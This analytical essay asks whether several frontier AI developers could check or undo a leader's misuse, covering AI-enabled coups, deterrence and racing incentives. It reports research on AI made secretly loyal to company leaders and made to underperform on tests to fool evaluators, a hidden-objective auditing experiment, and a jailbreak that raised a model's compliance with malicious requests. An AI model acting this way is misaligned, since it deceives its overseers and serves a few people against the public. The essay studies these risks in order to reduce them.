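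The comparison with the atomic bomb fails where Cotra's argument is strongest. A leading AI could help build its successor and so extend its developer's lead, whereas atomic bombs didn't help physicists design better bombs and the four-year lead didn't grow. A company could also deploy AI faster, because it can run as many copies as its installed chips allow, and those copies could do the watching, guarding and administration that bombs can't. A president who wanted to use the atomic monopoly needed generals, pilots and some public support, while the head of a company with loyal AI systems might need far fewer people to agree.

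Other differences make an AI leader weaker than the United States was. The United States was a sovereign state with the world's strongest economy, while an AI company operates under a government that can arrest its executives or seize its data centres. A company's lead could last only if its government were unable or unwilling to do either.

Secrecy could lengthen a lead, and theft could shorten it. A developer's strongest model can go unnoticed for months, whereas the whole world learned about the atomic bomb in August 1945. Soviet spies helped shorten the American lead on the bomb by passing on designs. Lifland and colleagues think that if companies build a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A thief with the complete model could close the gap almost at once, although it would run fewer copies if it had fewer chips.

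## Could rivals check or undo what a leader did?

Others could still stop a company with a lead of several months if they found out what it was doing, had a way to resist and acted in time. Rival developers might do this, but so could suppliers, courts, governments and the company's own staff, and many of their methods don't need AI as good as the leader's.

### Finding out

A company can misuse a model internally without leaving many traces outside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, pointed out that no rule required companies to tell the public how capable their internal models were. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using models internally, but these are confidential, so rivals don't see them. Davidson and colleagues add that a company's leaders could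 make a model secretly loyal to them and have it do badly on tests, so that an outside evaluator would underestimate its abilities.

Rivals learn about one another mostly from released models, leaks, and employees who change jobs or speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa, who discuss the case in an Indian Express column, argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees to learn of serious problems. Employees may also become a weaker source. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI systems do most AI research, a company's senior leaders might be the only people who still have access to its strongest models.

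In November 2026 OpenAI said that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to study its competitors, so this is good evidence that developers can't see much of one another's safety work. But OpenAI was also arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. A company that doesn't know how carefully a competitor tests its models might still notice if it launched a large cyber attack.

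Having more rivals improves the chance of discovery only if they can see different things. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a plan leaves no trace outside the company, and that otherwise each rival has an even chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of n rivals notices is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

This comes to 30% for one rival, 45% for two and 58% for five, and no number of rivals can raise it above 60%. Letting independent inspectors into the company would help more than adding a sixth rival, because inspectors could find plans that no rival can see.

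### Ways to resist

| Way to resist | Who could use it | Does it need AI as good as the leader's? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Staff, rivals, journalists | No | Needs evidence that others can check |
| Withholding chips or cloud service | Suppliers, governments | No | Chips the leader already owns keep working |
| Lawsuits, regulation, arrests | Governments, courts | No | Often slow, and officials must obey |
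| Threats or sabotage | Mainly governments | No | Could start a war |
| Inspecting the leader's models | Auditors, rivals | Partly | Needs the leader's permission or a legal order |
| Defensive AI, for oneself or a government | Rivals, security companies | Partly | Must be in place before the attack |
| Building an equal model | Rivals | Yes | Takes months, perhaps longer |

The first four methods don't depend on how many frontier developers exist. A country with one frontier developer and an effective government might therefore have more control over that developer than a country with five developers and weak courts has over its five.

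Defence against hacking depends most on the gap between models. Suppose the leader's model can find 100 flaws in an electricity company's software, and a rival's model can find 80 of them. The company could fix those 80, but the leader would need only one of the remaining 20 to break in. The company has other options, such as disconnecting its most important machines from the internet, so a weaker model is still useful. The leader can also help, as Anthropic did when it let partners search for flaws with Mythos, but a leader that planned an attack wouldn't.

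In inspections, access can matter as much as skill. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that had the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor with a legal right to the data might therefore do better than a rival developer without access to it. But Davidson and colleagues think that if one company were far ahead, there might be nobody outside it with the expertise to check its systems.

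### Acting in time

A coup can succeed within hours. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1981 coup in Ghana, carried out by ten soldiers, and the 1964 coup in Gabon, in which 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. France reversed the Gabon coup within about two days by sending troops and restoring M'Ba to office. The French had forces in the region, the plotters were few, and the government in Paris wanted him back. If any of these conditions had been missing, the coup might have lasted.

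Legal remedies are much slower. Complex competition cases often take years, according to Davidson and colleagues, and new laws can too. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. A chief executive could gain more time by hiding the company's size behind subsidiaries or firms that allies own.

Military defences take even longer to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of American Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If an adversary's AI found a way to track these submarines, the United States couldn't replace them in a few months.

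A cloud supplier can act fastest, but it would have to know what the customer was doing and be sure enough to risk a lawsuit. Most other methods would be too slow if progress sped up sharply. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years. If a government took those four months to open an investigation, the company would be far stronger by the time it began.

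### Seizures of power from inside

Davidson and colleagues argue that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider the risk much higher if there is only one frontier developer, but still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. They identify three causes:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey one person.
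- **Secret loyalty:** a developer's leaders train AI to serve them while it appears to serve its users, and the army later deploys it.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people alone can use the best AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Rival developers matter most in the third case. If other companies had similar systems, a government could use them to defend its networks, and the opposition could get political advice as good as the plotters'. But access can also become concentrated within a company. A chief executive could demand to use the strongest model without safeguards or monitoring, and a president could demand the same on grounds of national security. Even if two companies had equally good models, only two people might then be able to use them fully.

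In the first case, rivals might hardly matter. Suppose an army buys robots built to obey the president even when his orders are illegal, and he orders them to close the legislature. Having a better chatbot wouldn't let a competing company stop them. Competition could help earlier, when the army chooses its suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several independent providers. They also recommend rules to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

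Even several AI providers may not be enough for rivals to check a leader. In one scenario, military staff can choose among several AI advisers, but most use the same one because it is the best. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone that a coup already has the army's support. In another case, several defence companies sell separate weapons, but all the companies used the same developer's AI to design them, so the weapons could share a hidden flaw.

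These arguments are about AI that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues assume systems better than the best human experts at skills such as hacking and strategy, and the first two causes also require governments or armies to rely on such systems. Coups in mature democracies have been rare, partly because soldiers refuse to take part, but such systems could replace soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues think that if plotters seized only one country this way, other states could still prevent permanent rule, although treaties of non-interference might stop them from trying. Foreign developers would then matter more than domestic ones, because the new ruler could take over the domestic companies.

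### Deterrence between countries

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other after suffering an attack, which gave both a strong reason not to attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a version of this for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument has four steps:

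1. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others.
2. Other powers understand this and will watch its AI projects.
3. If they see a bid for dominance, they will sabotage it before it succeeds.
4. Each country expects this and holds back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. Their responses could range from spying and covert cyber attacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. To make the standoff more stable, the paper suggests that countries agree on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

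None of these responses requires AI as capable as the leading developer's. A country with no frontier developer could still damage a data centre, so counting only developers would miss this check. But the check is much weaker against a company's leaders. If the head of an American company were plotting against the American government, China could hardly bomb the company's data centres without risking war with the United States.

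Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation because it has to come first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model that shows why. In the nuclear case, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile is

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Secure weapons therefore make an attack unattractive. In the model's race to build artificial general intelligence, a country that comes second can't retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely. It also suffers the full disaster if the winner loses control of its AI. Waiting doesn't keep it safe, so the threat that kept the peace in the Cold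 War is missing.

If rivals must act before the leader succeeds, they need to know how close it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes the difficulty of knowing this as the weakest part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less computing infrastructure. A breakthrough could also come too fast to detect. A country that mistook a commercial cloud project for a bid for dominance might attack without cause, and spying on a rival to judge its progress could look the same as spying to steal its technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM also assumes there is a stage of AI progress that others can both detect and stop in time.

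Sabotage may also work only temporarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would probably slow progress rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became hard to sabotage by hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford is also sceptical of mutual sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

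Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival, so the choice is whether to agree on limits to those threats. This is a good argument for agreeing on limits, but it doesn't show that anyone would detect a breakthrough in time.

Fear could make countries act even if no decisive advantage is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that foreign governments might be extremely worried if only one country had powerful AI, while the AI's military value was still very uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were winning. They cite doubts that AI would cancel out nuclear weapons,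 since countermeasures might work and spies might soon copy any advantage. But they think even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Some researchers would rather reduce the need for threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader and is more likely to remain strong enough to resist it later.

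### Do weaker powers join against a stronger one?

Scholars of international relations have counted rival powers for much longer than anyone has counted AI developers. They call a system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has more. In 1972 David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a measure of how concentrated power was among the great powers from 1820 to 1965. They worked out each state's share of total population, city population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and soldiers, and averaged the six. Their concentration index is

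CON = √((HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n))

where n is the number of states. It runs from 0, when all have equal shares, to 1, when one has everything.

This index can separate cases that have the same HHI. It is 0.2 when two developers have 60% and 40% of compute, and 0.6 when four have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which better reflects how far ahead the leader is. But it is very sensitive to which developers are counted. Adding a third developer with almost no compute to the first case raises the index from 0.2 to about 0.53, although nothing has changed between the top two.

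For the five American developers' compute at the end of 2025, the index is about 0.17, which is low. However, William Thompson's *On Global War* (1988) treats a system as bipolar if two states together hold at least half of all capabilities and each holds at least a quarter. OpenAI had 28% of the five's compute and Google DeepMind 26%, so the five would form a bipolar system under this rule, even though their effective number is 4.5. Google DeepMind's share is barely above a quarter, so the system would be multipolar if that estimate were slightly too high.

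Singer, Bremer and Stuckey studied whether the concentration of power predicted war. They found less war in the nineteenth century when power was more evenly spread, but less in the twentieth century when it was more concentrated. A relationship between AI concentration and safety in one decade likewise might not hold in the next.

For reversibility, it matters more whether weaker states join forces against a dominant one. In Europe, coalitions defeated Napoleon and, later, Germany twice. But *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues, 2007) found no general tendency towards a balance of power in eight cases from other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all came to dominate systems that had contained several powers. Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, partly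 by making separate deals with some while it fought others.

Threatened states often failed to unite because each hoped others would bear the burden or because they recognised the danger too late. Leaders more often faced other limits, such as the difficulty of governing what they had conquered. AI could weaken that limit, since a conqueror could govern with AI officials.

The problem of leaving the cost to others can get worse as the number of rivals grows. In a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but whoever acts pays a cost. If n players decide separately, and the cost is a fraction c of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts in the game's symmetric equilibrium is

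c^(n / (n − 1))

If the burden of acting is half the benefit, nobody acts 25% of the time with two rivals and 42% of the time with five. These figures depend on the rivals being unable to agree on who should act, but a small group of companies whose leaders know one another probably could. They also depend on each rival being able to stop the leader alone. If stopping it took several of them, extra rivals would be more useful.

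*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over five centuries, European states often allied against the strongest land power but rarely against the leading sea power. They joined the sea power more often than they opposed it, and opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller when sea power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers were more interested in markets than in conquering other great powers.

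An AI developer that sells its models around the world looks more like the leading sea power. Its rivals' customers depend on it, governments want access to it, and it has no army on anyone's border. If the comparison holds, others would be more likely to work with a leading developer than to oppose it, at least until it did something plainly hostile. The comparison is loose because companies, unlike states, answer to governments, but it gives little support to the idea that rivals will automatically unite when one developer pulls ahead.

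### What the companies did in 2026

Developers can check one another only if each can see what the others do and impose consequences for misconduct. They can also act jointly by making and keeping a shared commitment. The public record for 2026 contains little evidence of developers checking one another and only early steps toward joint action.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, also endorsed the call, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI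 Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Altman's promise is the closest of these to joint action, because it matched another company's commitment. The evaluators could also help rivals find out what a leader did, depending on what they can see and whom they can tell. Rivals can't act on an evaluator's findings if the evaluator reports only to the company's management.

At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Each company is promising to supervise itself, and no court can enforce the accord. It might still help if the auditors published comparable results, because the companies could then see who was falling short.

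OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows why joint restraint is hard. A company that slows down alone loses ground, so each company needs to know that the others are slowing down too. Sharma and Monalisa describe how a company may recognise the danger of moving quickly and still decide that it can't slow down because a competitor won't.

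In its November statement, OpenAI proposed standards under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. To measure the levels, it favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gave each word in a passage a one-in-eight chance of coming next, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would have a lower number. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure, so competitors have something to compare with. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way, and an independent tester would have to confirm them.

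Shared standards could lead companies to check one another, because those that had accepted the same limits would have a reason to watch for cheating. But competitors who agree to restrict what they build risk breaking competition law, and large companies could write the standards so that newcomers found them hard to meet. Keeping new rivals out would remove some of the pressure that makes companies watch one another.

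### When a count gives false comfort

Rivals may not want to stop a leader whose actions also benefit them. If a leading company used its best model to defeat a law that made AI developers pay for the harm they cause, its competitors would also avoid paying. They might help, or at least stay silent. A count of five companies would not show this shared interest. The only opposition might come from groups without frontier AI, such as consumer organisations and unions.

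Similar models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Unrelated errors on four-option questions would match about a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If a government asked three companies' models to check a fourth company's code for hidden flaws, all three might miss the same flaw, so their approvals would be much weaker evidence than they seemed.

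The five American developers also share one government, which could press all of them to stop competing or criticising it. Segal describes an example in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other technology companies, while American forces were still using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran.

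Anthropic's resistance shows that the American government can't simply command every developer. But when one company refuses a government's request, the work may just go to a competitor, so a refusal has much more effect if the other developers refuse too. Having several developers offers less protection the more each one fears losing government contracts or getting the same designation.

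## Can more developers make mistakes harder to undo?

Rivals might stop a company from seizing power, but they couldn't reverse some other harms. If a developer lost control of a dangerous AI system, or published one that helps people make biological weapons, four equally strong competitors might not be able to undo the damage. Each competitor could also make the same mistake. Adding developers could therefore make a seizure of power easier to undo while making other irreversible disasters more likely.

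### Why close rivals might take more risks

A developer that delays a model for extra tests risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In its 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI warned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that got close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

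*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains a model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a certain level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Every team gains by being slightly less careful than the others, so they all cut back on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress, so having rivals watch each other could make the race more dangerous.

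In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model AI competition and find that when more firms divide the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

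Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that slows down may lose the market to a rival. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the danger, measured by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe, by more than

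N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the market prize as a share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's delay must remove 8.3 percentage points of summed risk to be worthwhile. If a rule bound all the labs, the delay would be worthwhile at 0.25 points, because no lab would lose ground to another.

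| Case | Risk a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 50% research share for three labs is also an assumption. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. The jump from three labs to four is also hard to believe, because four labs in the model would serve no customers at all. OpenAI had at least four serious rivals in 2025 and still used about half of its compute for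 customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the model, which probably makes the labs race harder than real companies would.

In the laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people behaved somewhat as these models predict. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. A game with small stakes is weak evidence of how a company's board would act. But if real developers react the same way, the least careful may be those just behind the leader, and a count of rivals relies on those same developers.

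Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a competing firm may hold back and let its rivals discover the problems first. But they find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms use similar technology, as the leading developers largely do.

### When no single developer can stop

A single developer can end the work by deciding to stop, but if there are several, all of them have to stop. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's commitment would slow the others, but the firms in their model also need a way to make the commitment credible.

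The same problem arises between countries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause AI development because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

Researchers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations where any one of several actors can take a step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 19% with two developers and 47% with six.

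### Models that nobody can take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it, ban a user or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can also remove the safeguards, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out. The paper cites tests by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek but did not run the tests.

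Rules for a few leading companies can't fix this afterwards. A paper from RAND argues that open-weight models and millions of AI agents are already in wide use and largely uncontrolled. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to six months, which gives defenders time to prepare only if they know what to expect.

Published weights can also make power easier to resist, because a leader can't take them away from the people using them. The same release may let a small country defend its networks and let a criminal attack them. Whether the release makes the world safer depends on which use is easier and who has enough chips to run the model at scale. Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, the race would slow to the pace it would have under a common rule, since no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late, keep some work private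 and have foreign competitors, so they would get only part of that benefit.

Theft is just as hard to reverse. A commenter on Forethought's analysis of whether the West should have a single AGI project supposes that spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If the spies divided their effort among three projects, they might have a 33% chance at each and a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. The commenter made these numbers up, and the 70% figure depends on the chances being independent. One of the analysis's authors replied that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

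### The case for fewer developers, or one

A government worried about all this might prefer a single project. People in the US have discussed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project among governments instead. One version would copy Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s, and treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

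A commenter in the same discussion as the theft example compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some safe systems and some hostile ones. More projects mean more draws. If a hostile system could do more damage than a safe one could prevent, it makes sense to draw as rarely as possible and to study each ball before drawing again. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that a careful team that finishes first may have no way to protect people from a careless team that finishes soon after.

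Having fewer developers doesn't have to mean having only one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain more support, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. In her team's model, extra resources reduce the danger when there are few firms but increase it when there are many.

Anthropic wants to reduce the number of close rivals by widening the lead of the United States and its allies over China. Its paper argues that they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls on chips and preventing Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies to release models before testing them properly and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a clear lead would give democracies time to set rules and more influence over the rules China sets. The two-firm model in *Cooperating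 against Catastrophe* (2026) gives this some support. In one of its possible outcomes, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races.

These policies would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its competitors. The safety benefit also depends on the leaders using their extra time to be careful. Bessent refused a pause when American models were already several months ahead, although Anthropic could reply that a longer lead would have given him less reason to refuse.

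The larger problem is that the lead would weaken foreign checks. At the recent pace, and by the rule of thumb that links index scores to task length, a lead of 12 to 24 months would let American models handle tasks 7 to 48 times as long as Chinese ones could. If someone then used AI to take over the American government, no Chinese developer would have comparable systems to use against the new rulers. The safety of Anthropic's plan therefore depends on the leading democracy's own courts, elections and companies.

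### The case for keeping several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought lean against a single project, and their reasoning answers much of the case above. They accept that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate separate companies to slow their race. Companies also have some reason to inspect competitors' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

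Combining American computing power in one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. The United States might get further ahead and be able to slow down later, but China might combine its own efforts in response. An American project created to beat China would also be politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

Hadshar, Davidson and their colleagues are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have fewer outside experts able to expose wrongdoing and less need to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project more easily than five. Its designers could limit it to training and testing models, and let private companies adapt and sell them. But the people in charge could later abandon that rule, whereas companies in a competitive market must sell good products to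 survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* goes further, suggesting that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and her colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and say a much higher estimate could change their conclusion. Gan starts from 75%. Someone who shares Gan's starting point has good reason to fear racing more than concentration.

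One of the Forethought authors also answered the urn argument, saying that more projects mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that one success could help everyone, for example by proving that a method works. By this reasoning, five projects, two of which have solved the problem, are better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The other commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge. The author later became more worried about racing and concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

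In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) adds that safety depends on finding errors, so more researchers should be able to work at the frontier, not only those a few private labs hire.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose adding a developer outside the United States and China. Middle powers, such as European countries, would form a partnership and pool their chips, data and researchers. They argue that countries without frontier AI must either fall behind or depend on American or Chinese systems, which the suppliers could restrict. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

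Such a partnership would add a frontier developer that neither Washington nor Beijing could command, which the present group lacks. But its limited computing power would be a difficulty. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, 500,000 chips would equal 1.25 million H100s, fewer than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek came close to the frontier while spending far less than its rivals. The partnership would also add a competitor to the race, though having to satisfy several governments might make it more cautious than a company with investors.

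### A worked trade-off

A simple calculation shows how the two dangers can pull in opposite directions. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose each of n developers has an independent 2% chance each year of causing an irreversible accident. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year that someone who controls one of them tries to seize power, and that each rival has a chance q of stopping the attempt. The chance of at least one of the two disasters in a year is

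1 − 0.98ⁿ × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹)

The table compares strong rivals, which each have a 50% chance of stopping the attempt, with weak ones, which each have a 10% chance.

| Developers | Accident | Successful seizure, strong rivals | Either disaster, strong rivals | Successful seizure, weak rivals | Either disaster, weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.0% | **11.8%** |
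| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.5% | **8.2%** | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 15.5% |

The total is lowest with three developers if rivals are strong, but with only one if they are weak, because each weak newcomer adds its full accident risk but little protection. A second developer reduces the total only if its chance of stopping the first is at least about 18%.

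Racing lowers the number of developers at which total risk is smallest. If every additional developer raised everyone's accident risk by one percentage point, total risk with strong rivals would be lowest with two developers, at 10.6%. Shared flaws raise that number. If all the developers used the same methods, so that an accident would happen to all of them or none, the accident risk would stay at 2% however many there were, and adding rivals would always reduce total risk.

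### How to read a rise in the count

The number of frontier developers is evidence about whether a seizure of power could be reversed, since a rival with similar AI could oppose it. It is very weak evidence about whether anyone could recover from a runaway system, a published weapon recipe or a stolen model, and for those dangers a higher count is, if anything, a bad sign.

The first few additions to a very small group matter most. Going from one developer to two can halve the risk of an unopposed seizure of power, as it does in the table. Going from six to eight changes that risk very little and adds two more places where something could go wrong. A second or third strong developer is therefore much more welcome than an eighth.

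A newcomer that publishes its weights, has few chips and does little testing adds less protection and more danger than one with its own data centres and careful staff. The count can also rise because of a security failure. If a group stole the leader's best model and began running it, an observer would count one more organisation at the frontier.

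## How quickly could the number of frontier developers fall?

A count of frontier developers works as a warning only if it starts falling while somebody can still respond. Since 2023 the count has moved slowly, and mostly upwards. But how fast it could fall depends on the cause. Rising costs would take years to push companies out, while a government could take over several in days.

### How many developers the market can pay for

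A developer pays upfront to build a frontier model, and the cost doesn't depend on how many customers the developer gets. Answering each question then costs little. This combination of high fixed costs and low running costs can create a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

Suppose the industry earns a profit of G a year before it pays for training, n developers share that profit equally, and each must spend F a year to stay at the frontier. They can all cover their costs only if

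n ≤ G / F

If the cost of frontier models (F) grows faster than expected profits (G), the market has room for fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) described this tendency towards monopoly in *Concentrating Intelligence*, but they couldn't tell which would rise faster.

Estimates of annual growth in training costs range from about 2.4-fold, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), to about 3.1-fold, in a study that Korinek and Vipra cite. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that a frontier model cost around $100 million. At 2.4-fold annual growth, that would reach about $1 billion by the end of 2026. In a scenario from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026, rising to $18 billion in 2030, or to $38 billion if memory chips run short.

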